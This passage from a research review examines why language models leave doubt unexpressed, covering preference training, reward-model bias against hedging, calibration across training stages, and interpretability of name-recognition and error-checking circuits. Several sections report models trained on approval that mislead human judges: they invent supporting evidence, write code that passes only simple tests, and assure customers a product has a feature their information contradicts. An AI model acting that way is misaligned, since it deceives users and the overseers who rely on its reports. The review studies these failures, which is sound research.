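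Behaviour is better evidence of whether the guessing is deliberate. A model that guesses strategically should stop when guessing lowers its expected score. GPT-5-mini's answers changed with the instructions in roughly this way, but the four larger models kept answering at penalties where abstaining would have scored higher. That looks more like a trained habit of answering, which the instructions only partly overcame, than a strategy or a plan to mislead anyone.

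### Why it doesn't explain unexpressed answers

The incentive view explains unexpressed doubt well. Nearly every exam question has an answer, so a model trained on such questions does better by giving a specific year, and it may keep doing this when a user asks about Marta Obrecht, who never existed. Raters who prefer confident-sounding answers could strengthen this habit, but right-or-wrong grading would produce it without them.

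Grading without credit for "I don't know" can't be the origin of all unexpressed doubt, because Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese base model showed the same habit without any grader. Rewards can later strengthen or reduce the habit.

Unexpressed answers are a bigger difficulty for this view. If the question is Australia's capital, right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for "Canberra" and none for "Sydney". A model whose internals favour Canberra but which writes Sydney misses a point, so training for accuracy should push it towards the answer it encodes. Yang and colleagues saw some of this effect when they rewarded correct short answers and recall improved.

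A defender of this view could reply that reinforcement learning only strengthens answers that a model produces during training. For more than half of the questions in *Inside-Out*, 1,000 attempts never included the right answer, so a reward for being right would have had nothing to reinforce. This may well be why training for accuracy doesn't close such gaps, but it doesn't explain how a model comes to favour an answer internally without being able to produce it.

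## The view that human preferences reward sounding sure

Developers can grade answers as right or wrong only when they have a correct answer to compare with. Much of what users ask has no such answer, so developers also train assistants on human preferences. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training will teach a model to sound sure whether or not it has reason to. The model's hidden states would still encode doubt, but the model would learn to leave it out of the text.

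### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

In preference training, a reward model first learns to predict which of two responses people will choose. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives one score to a whole response. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the penalty it learns from as

−log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

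where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference into a probability. The penalty shrinks as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to write responses that score highly. (A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model.)

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a response is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct responses, but they train on the reward model's score, which imitates human approval. Raters who can't check a fact have to judge the response by something else, such as its fluency or certainty, and the reward model learns to score responses the same way. Because the reward model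 scores only text, nothing in the process rewards a language model for matching what it writes to what it encodes.

Suppose a user asks when Marta Obrecht, the chemist who never existed, moved to Leiden. Raters compare "The answer is 1931" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1931". They can't look up the date, and 70% of them prefer the first. The reward model fits these choices best when the direct response scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the hedged one. During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, with some weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The highest total reward is then at

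odds of the direct response = odds before training × e^(score difference/β)

If the model originally gave the two responses equally often, it would give the direct one 84% of the time after training with β = 0.5, and 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the direct response almost every time. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the date is right or on how much uncertainty the model's hidden states encode.

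Raters' preference for confident responses would change if they could check them. If raters who noticed the error in a confident response preferred the hedged one 90% of the time, the two responses would score the same once raters noticed the error in a third of cases.

### Reward models that mark down doubt

Raters seem to penalise hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises studies in which raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study where reward models gave hedged statements negative scores. Plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so the scores may discourage admitting doubt more than they encourage emphasis.

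Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to confidence expressed in numbers instead of words. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from a benchmark. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even if the response was bad. When the better of two responses had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than before the scores were added.

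The effect on the trained assistants was less clear. In Llama3-8B, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell in nine of 12 comparisons, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration. On school mathematics with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These figures suggest that the model's stated confidence was about 99% both before and after training and that only its accuracy changed, so preference training can't have caused the overconfidence on this task.

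Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. This reduced the assistant's calibration error on science exam questions to 0.027, compared with 0.068 under the ordinary reward. Its accuracy was about 90% in both cases, but the AUC of its stated confidence was slightly lower, at 0.61 rather than 0.65. Training had apparently lowered the assistant's stated confidence in general, without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

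Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a prominent benchmark, on pairs of answers much like the two about Marta Obrecht. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer was hedged.

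Fein and colleagues then removed the direction that represents hedging from the reward models' hidden states. Afterward, each reward model tended to prefer the direct wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged wording on questions where it had not. The reward models evidently encoded some information about their own likely errors, but a general bias against hedging had masked it in their scores. Fein and colleagues didn't measure how much of this bias passes to an assistant trained on these scores.

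### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, both small and old by current standards. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

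| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot site | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests per problem | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the second, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The reading model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

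So approval can rise without accuracy, but these results don't show that the models encoded any doubt about their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had detected planted flaws in another model's programs with an AUC of 0.993. It did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training. A different probe might have detected those errors, but the models may also have argued for wrong answers that their hidden states favoured too.

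Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with a measure of its belief. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. In their experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The model's private information indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it did not, or was inconclusive. The table shows what Llama-3-8B told the customer before and after training that rewarded immediate satisfaction.

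| Private information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before → after | Said it was unknown, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Their "Bullshit Index" is then

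1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. A perfectly consistent liar also scores 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs just as closely. The training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

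This is the clearest demonstration that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims diverge from the information it has. The fall in "unknown" answers, from 62.3% to 9.7%, also fits the preference view's prediction that models will leave doubt unexpressed. But the facts were in the prompt, not stored in the weights, and the model's "belief" was measured from a second output rather than from its hidden states. The model also played a sales role, which carries an unusually strong incentive to please. Customers who gave feedback after receiving the product would reward quite different answers.

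### Base models and their post-trained versions

If the gap came from human preferences, base models shouldn't have it, and early evidence seemed to fit. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared calibration curves, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse, even when it makes them more accurate. Later studies found the same pattern.

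Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should match a model's confidence to its accuracy wherever the correction is easy to learn. If a model gives its top answers to some group of questions a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right, lowering those probabilities would reduce its pretraining penalty. Preference training doesn't penalise the mismatch in this way. To test the argument, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned in writing first.

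However, this kind of calibration is measured over many answers, and a user usually sees only one. A base model might write "1931" in 30% of its attempts at a question, and be right on 30% of the questions where it gives an answer that often. It would then be perfectly calibrated, even if it never expressed doubt when it wrote "1931".

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide figures that separate the two in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used four methods to measure each model's confidence in every option, right or wrong. The table gives the calibration error, averaged over the six models.

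| How the confidence is measured | Base models | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True), the probability of calling the option true | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| A percentage the model writes | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all four worse. But the base models' written percentages were already much less accurate than their probabilities. The percentage's error exceeded that of P(True) by about 0.30 before post-training and 0.32 after, so on this measure the gap between encoded and stated confidence hardly grew. However, base models have had little training in rating answers on a scale, so some of their poor percentages may come from that lack of training rather than from a failure to express encoded doubt.

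Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models rated an answer 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when the conversation presented it as their own rather than the user's. Models might acquire this habit if they learn to defend their responses in order to please raters, but the study didn't test which part of post-training causes it.

### Which stage does the damage

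Only some stages of post-training use preferences. OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so the stages' effects can be measured separately. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, using the average probability of the tokens in each answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference training with DPO, and 0.212 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. When confidence in the final model's answers was instead computed from the base model's probabilities, the error was only 0.027.

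If 0.027 is a fair starting point, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly three quarters of the increase in calibration error, before any training on preference pairs, and DPO caused less than a fifth. Human preferences may still affect the earlier stage, since developers choose which example responses a model should imitate and may well choose confident ones. The base model was also not well calibrated on two harder sets of questions, where its error was above 0.2, although that was about half the final model's.

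Supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model, with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data, which included exercises in judging its own answers. The calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, with DPO showing a pattern similar to the latter. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as the method.

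A single figure for each stage can also mislead when a model reasons at length. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it began reasoning, but after it finished, its confidence was a better guide to which attempts to trust than the confidence of models trained in other ways.

### What post-training leaves in the hidden states

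Poorer calibration in the output could mean that post-training has destroyed the internal signal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of base, fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To locate stored facts, the study ran a model on a false statement, replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from a true statement, and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". In Llama, the pattern of influence across positions was almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

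They then found a direction for truth in each version by comparing its average hidden states for true and false statements. A probe built from the base version of Llama classified the post-trained version's hidden states with 81 to 99% accuracy, in each case within four points of a probe built from the post-trained version itself. Steering the post-trained version with the base version's direction changed its true-or-false verdicts about as well as steering it with its own direction.

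Post-training left the representation of truth largely as it was but built a new mechanism for refusing harmful requests. Adding the post-trained version's own refusal direction to it made it refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base version's made it refuse only 8%. Post-training's effect on confidence is less well understood. Du and colleagues examined neurons that make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first. These neurons were much the same in all versions, so they can't explain why post-trained models are more confident.

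The truth experiments used simple statements that researchers had written, such as which country a city is in. Tan and colleagues studied answers that models wrote themselves. They fitted a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to the base model's, without using labels for which answers were right, and fed the result into the base model's output layer. For OLMo 2 on TriviaQA, the confidence calculated this way had a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.212 for the model's own probabilities. As Tan and colleagues point out, the information needed for good calibration survived post-training. It was in the last hidden state, but the model's own output layer didn't produce well-calibrated probabilities from it.

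Reinforcement learning without human preferences can have a similar effect. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), some models began giving the same verdict on every statement after training with checkable rewards. A probe fitted before that training could still separate true statements from false ones.

### Why preferences can't be the origin

Human preferences can't explain a gap that exists in base models, and both GPT-J and the Classical Chinese model had one. The written percentages in the six newer base models also suggest that the gap doesn't come from preferences, as does the truth direction that Du and colleagues found before post-training.

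A defender of the preference view could reply that we shouldn't expect a base model to hedge, because it continues text and isn't answering anyone. Post-training is the first stage at which a model could learn to tell a user that it is unsure, yet it often fails to learn this. This is plausibly in part because raters dislike hedges and exams give no credit for "I don't know". On this weaker version of the view, preferences prevent training from closing the gap between what a model internally encodes and what it says, and sometimes widen that gap, as in the shopping experiment. None of the studies above tests this directly by comparing a probe for doubt with the wording of the same model's answers before and after preference training.

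Preferences might also suppress a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the user's answer in 24 to 63% of cases. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to write "Sydney" for a user who seems to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even if its hidden states favour Canberra. In a multiple-choice experiment described later, only the post-trained version of a model fails. But when the user suggests no answer, preferences don't reward "Sydney" over "Canberra", because it sounds no surer.

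## The view that recognising a name and recalling a fact are separate circuits

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, so post-training must connect that response to some internal signal. The signal could be a failure to recall the fact, or something easier to detect, such as an unfamiliar name. If it's the name, a model will decline questions about people it has never read about, but guess when it recognises a person and can't recall the fact.

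In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses separate circuits to recognise a name and recall a fact. On their account, "can't answer" features are active by default, features for known names switch them off, and other parts of the model recall the fact.

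### Tracing the circuit

The researchers built a stand-in for Haiku in which 30 million features replace the MLPs' calculations. Only a few features are active on any one prompt. The researchers labelled each feature by reading texts in which it was active. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output, and used this to map the main connections. Because the map describes the stand-in, they tested it by strengthening or weakening the same features in Haiku itself.

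The researchers first asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. The "can't answer" features received input directly from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. They were strengthened by "unknown name" features, which also seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them. The word "sport" activated features that promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them, and Haiku apologised that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers left out the chat format and had Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The abstention therefore depends on the assistant role, which a model learns in post-training.

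For Michael Jordan, whose name and sport Haiku knew, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known name" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so Haiku did not abstain. The Jordan features also helped produce the answer by raising the logit of "basketball" through a separate path.

Those two effects did not occur together when the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. This allowed Haiku to give a title that was plausible for someone who works on deep learning. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, Haiku declined,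 and none of the "known answer" features were active.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because Haiku's guess drew on his field of research. He has also written well-known papers, and the experiments don't show whether Haiku would have named one if asked a different question. Haiku may therefore have failed to recall a title it had stored, while the response that would have made it decline to answer was suppressed.

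### Switching the responses on and off

| Question about | Change to Haiku's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" greatly weakened | Eventually declines |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" weakened | Sometimes gives a reply such as "Underspecified" |
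| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" strengthened | Still doesn't decline |

The first four results fit the proposed circuit, but the last doesn't. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence is also limited to four names and one model that is now two years old. The researchers chose cases where the method had worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their maps also take the model's attention patterns as given, even though attention heads carry facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer. The maps can therefore show that Haiku guessed about Karpathy, but not why it failed to retrieve a real title.

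### Known and unknown names in open models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in open models, including Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by

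share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature's overall rating was its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that scored 0.8 for players but 0.3 for songs would rate only 0.3. The researchers searched for features of unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, one responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

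Ferrando and colleagues then steered the assistant version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without steering and nearly all when they added the "unknown" feature. It declined far fewer when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to that feature's direction. Adding the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often on average, although in one case it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

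They steered the model by adding a vector about twice as large as the hidden state. A vector that large could make a model decline to answer even if the feature normally has little influence. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two features, treats steering and ordinary use of the features as separate questions. The weight change is better evidence of ordinary use because it adds nothing to the hidden states.

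Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, responds to steering in both directions. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered it along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the model's refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered its refusal rate on unknown names from 73% to zero.

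### How separate the circuits are

Recognition and recall involve different parts of the model, but "separate circuits" is a little too strong, because in Gemma 2 2B recognition partly controls recall. A few attention heads in the later layers fetch facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and adding the "known" feature increased it.

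This connection is one possible explanation for unexpressed answers. If a model fails to recognise a name whose facts it has stored, the heads that fetch those facts may attend too little to the name, and the model may decline a question it could have answered. But the connection can't explain why a model would write "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, because any model is likely to recognise the name "Australia".

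### Why training might favour familiarity

Recognising names helps even a base model predict text. After a familiar name, the next words often depend on facts about that person, while after an unfamiliar one the best prediction is whatever usually follows such a name. Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition features with a tool trained on the base model, yet these features also controlled whether the assistant declined to answer. Evidently, pretraining had produced the recognition and post-training connected it to a new response. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage the model to decline. If most of these examples involve obscure names, a model can learn when to decline from the familiarity of the name alone.

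Familiarity with a name is also a fairly good guide to whether a model can answer a question about it. Suppose a model can answer 80% of 600 questions about familiar names and 5% of 400 questions about unfamiliar names.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Answer only if the name is familiar | 480 | 120 | 400 |

The familiarity rule removes 380 errors but also 20 right answers. Training a model on examples that teach it to abstain would therefore strongly reinforce the rule, and all 120 remaining errors would be like the one about Karpathy.

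Timing may matter too. Haiku's false answer began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", so the model had begun an answer that required a title several tokens before it had to produce one. It could recognise the name by then, but may not yet have retrieved any title to check.

Real models show the same broad relation between familiarity and accuracy. Brzezinka asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to describe people and places from Polish Wikipedia. Its answers were correct 6% of the time for subjects in the bottom tenth by page views and 68% of the time for those in the top tenth. The model's internal familiarity signal helped predict errors even after he accounted for page views. But nearly a third of its answers about the most-viewed subjects were wrong.

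### Recognition without recall

An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), measured recognition and recall in the same models. The study tested four Bielik models with questions about who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were. In every model, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.99. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, which suggests it wasn't just detecting odd letter combinations in the invented names.

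The ability to describe the famous athletes depended much more on model size. The models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 correctly in all five attempts. The grading was harsh and counted some answers as wrong because they were cut off, but the counts also rose with size under a more lenient standard, to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even the smallest model recognised famous athletes, but it credited them with championships they had never won.

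Within the famous group, no internal measure reliably predicted which descriptions would be wrong. The best probe had an AUC of 0.93 in the largest model, but in several other tests the probe did no better than one fitted to shuffled labels. With only 42 athletes, this is weak evidence that the models lacked a signal for these errors. The result does show that a signal can identify unfamiliar names nearly perfectly and still be of little use for detecting false details about familiar people.

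The Bielik models also almost never acted on the familiarity signal. They declined to answer in 2 of 2,520 responses, although two thirds of the questions concerned obscure or invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have made them less likely to decline. But with the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The familiarity signal doesn't by itself make a model decline, and the difference between the models probably comes from post-training.

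### Evidence that confidence comes from answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that they know the answer, before answering. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *SCIURus*, whether this confidence comes from the process that produces the answer or from a separate one. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question, then trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question.

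In one experiment, researchers replaced the name in a question with zeros, which lowered both the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence. They then restored one hidden state at a time from a normal run. If answering and confidence use the same parts of the model, each restoration should reverse the same proportion of each drop. Suppose that zeroing the name lowers the right answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and the probe's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one hidden state brings the confidence halfway back, to 0.5, it should also bring the right answer's probability halfway back, to 0.45. Predictions like this explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

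Another experiment removed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. The layers that mattered most for accuracy also tended to matter most for the probe, a relation stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The fit was looser, however, typically explaining about a third of the variation. Teplica and colleagues conclude that, at least for recall, a model's confidence may come mainly from its question-answering process rather than from separate reasoning about uncertainty.

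### How both findings could hold

Lindsey and colleagues changed individual features, while Teplica and colleagues changed whole hidden states and layers. Recognition and recall both start from the name, and their features may sit in the same layers. If so, blanking the name would disrupt both, and restoring a hidden state would bring both back, even if they used different features.

Teplica and colleagues also left out the questions that would best separate recognition from recall. Their restoration experiment used only questions where the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 5%, because below that there was little accuracy to lose or restore. They excluded, for example, a question about which instrument the jazz trumpeter Terence Blanchard plays. The model got it wrong even though the probe was confident, much as Haiku's "known answer" features were active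 for Karpathy.

Finally, a probe can read information that the model's abstention circuit doesn't use. A failed recall may leave a trace that a probe can detect, while the known-name features have already suppressed the model's admission that it doesn't know. That would be a clear case of unexpressed doubt, and it requires both findings to be true. If the name's familiarity also makes the probe wrong, as it may have with Blanchard, the model has no detectable doubt to express.

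Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of such a trace in Gemma 2B, an older model. They looked only at questions the model had answered and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two is generally active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before the answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. So the model showed some internal sign of doubt on questions it answered, though the feature may partly reflect how familiar the name was.

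A better test would be to ask the model for several facts about each of many famous people, including facts it can recall and facts it can't. A probe's reading should vary between facts about the same person if confidence comes from recall, and stay much the same if it comes from recognition. Researchers could then weaken the known-name features and check whether the model starts declining to answer while the probe's reading stays the same.

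### Whether other models decline by default

Haiku's default may not be typical. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten assistant models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any token that could begin an abstention. They then calculated how much each attention head and MLP raised or lowered this margin.

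The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and the parts that favoured abstaining in later ones. Even when a model abstained, the running total favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers. For 27% of the unanswerable questions, on average, the later parts did not reverse that total. These models seem to lean towards answering and switch to abstaining late, if at all, whereas Haiku seems to lean towards declining until it recognises a name.

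The contrast is less direct than it looks, because most of the unanswerable questions lacked a definite answer or a necessary document, and few were unanswerable because of an unfamiliar name. Lindsey and colleagues also use "default" to describe what activates the "can't answer" features, not how early those features affect the output. But if the difference is real, Haiku would probably decline to say when Marta Obrecht, the invented chemist, moved to Leiden, unless her name resembled a famous one. A Bielik model would probably give a year, even though its hidden states indicate that her name is unfamiliar.

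## The view that the check runs in the wrong place or is blocked

A model can compute the right answer and have a working check for errors, yet miss an error because the answer never reaches the check. The check may run before the model has computed the answer, or after the model has written a wrong one. Another part of the model may also block the answer from reaching the check.

The timing problem arises because a model computes its layers in order. During one pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have added to the hidden states. Attention can carry information from an earlier token to a later one, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. If a model works out a sum in layer 22, layers 23 and above can use the result at later tokens, but layer 12 can't. The lower layers can use the result only after the model writes "13", because that token is then fed in at the first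 layer and becomes available to every layer.

### A check that runs before the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced a failure of this kind in four small models. Each prompt gave a word problem and a worked solution. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, and the solution wrongly states that she has 5 + 8 = 16. The model then had to judge the solution in its next token, with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

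Every solution included the total twice, once in the sum and once in a closing sentence. The models usually detected the error when only one total was wrong, but rarely when both were wrong in the same way. The table counts a model as right only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct version.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places | Layers of the checking heads | Layer where the copied result came from |
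|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% | 12–13 of 28 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% | 13 of 28 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% | 4–10 of 28 | 16 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% | 10–16 of 32 | 24 |

All four models predicted the right total for every sum, so they could do the arithmetic. To find out why they accepted wrong totals, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection inside a model affected the difference between the logits of "valid" and "invalid". Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's verdicts, and most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the closing sentence.

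The circuit included attention heads called consistency heads, which compare the two totals digit by digit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one in layer 12 links a digit in the closing sentence to the corresponding digit in the sum if they match. When the sum gives 16 and the closing sentence gives 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When both give 16, all the digits match, just as they would in a correct solution. The heads can therefore detect that the two totals differ, but not that 5 + 8 isn't 16.

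To test this, the researchers ran the models on solutions with the same error in both places, but replaced the heads' attention patterns with ones from solutions where only the sum was wrong. The models then caught many more of the repeated errors. The researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by more than three, so the result shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not how strongly they normally do.

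The parts of the model that compute 13 are mostly in layers above the heads that do the checking. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct total from the hidden states only in the upper layers, well above those heads. By the time the model has computed 13, the check has already compared 16 with 16 and detected no error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then moved the result to where the check could use it. They added Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer-22 hidden state at the "1" of "16" to its layer-1 hidden state at the "6". A model predicts each token at the position before it, so the upper layers at the "1" probably contain the "3" that the model expects next. Adding that state at the "6" would make the expected digit available before the check begins. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and the model remained about as good at catching errors in the sum alone. A general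 bias towards "invalid" can't explain the gain, because the model also had to accept the correct solutions. Similar changes helped the other three models, though Llama improved only modestly.

This is strong evidence that the model had the information it needed but the check couldn't access it. The differences between models are harder to interpret. A probe could partly read the right total from Phi-3-Mini's middle layers, and Phi-3-Mini caught more repeated errors than any other model, as this account predicts. But Qwen2.5-Math also had some trace of the total in its middle layers, and it caught the fewest.

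The order of the layers explains why a check in layer 12 fails, but not why the model has no check in layer 25, where the total would be available. Training apparently never produced one, perhaps because comparing two written numbers is enough to catch most errors in ordinary text. The experiment also covered only the addition of single-digit numbers, in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters that had to judge a solution without writing out any steps. A model might also check "Sydney" before it has retrieved "Canberra", but Bertolazzi and colleagues tested no factual questions.

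### A signal that comes after the words

A check can also come too late in the text. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked where a probe gets its information when it rates an answer that a model has already written. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions, and concluded that the signal comes from two sources, information that flows from the question to the answer and the written answer itself.

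They separated the two with a test called attention knockout. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they blocked all later tokens from attending to "capital" and "South Carolina" in every layer up to the one the probe read. If this changed the probe's classification of the answer, they called the signal question-anchored; otherwise, they called it answer-anchored. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words in the question had much less effect.

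In another test, called token patching, the researchers replaced the key words of a question with those from another question but kept the answer the same. For example, "Columbia" is right for a question about South Carolina but wrong for the same question about Ohio. The probe's prediction changed far more often for answers with a question-anchored signal than for the rest. Finally, the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's predictions hardly changed for answers with an answer-anchored signal.

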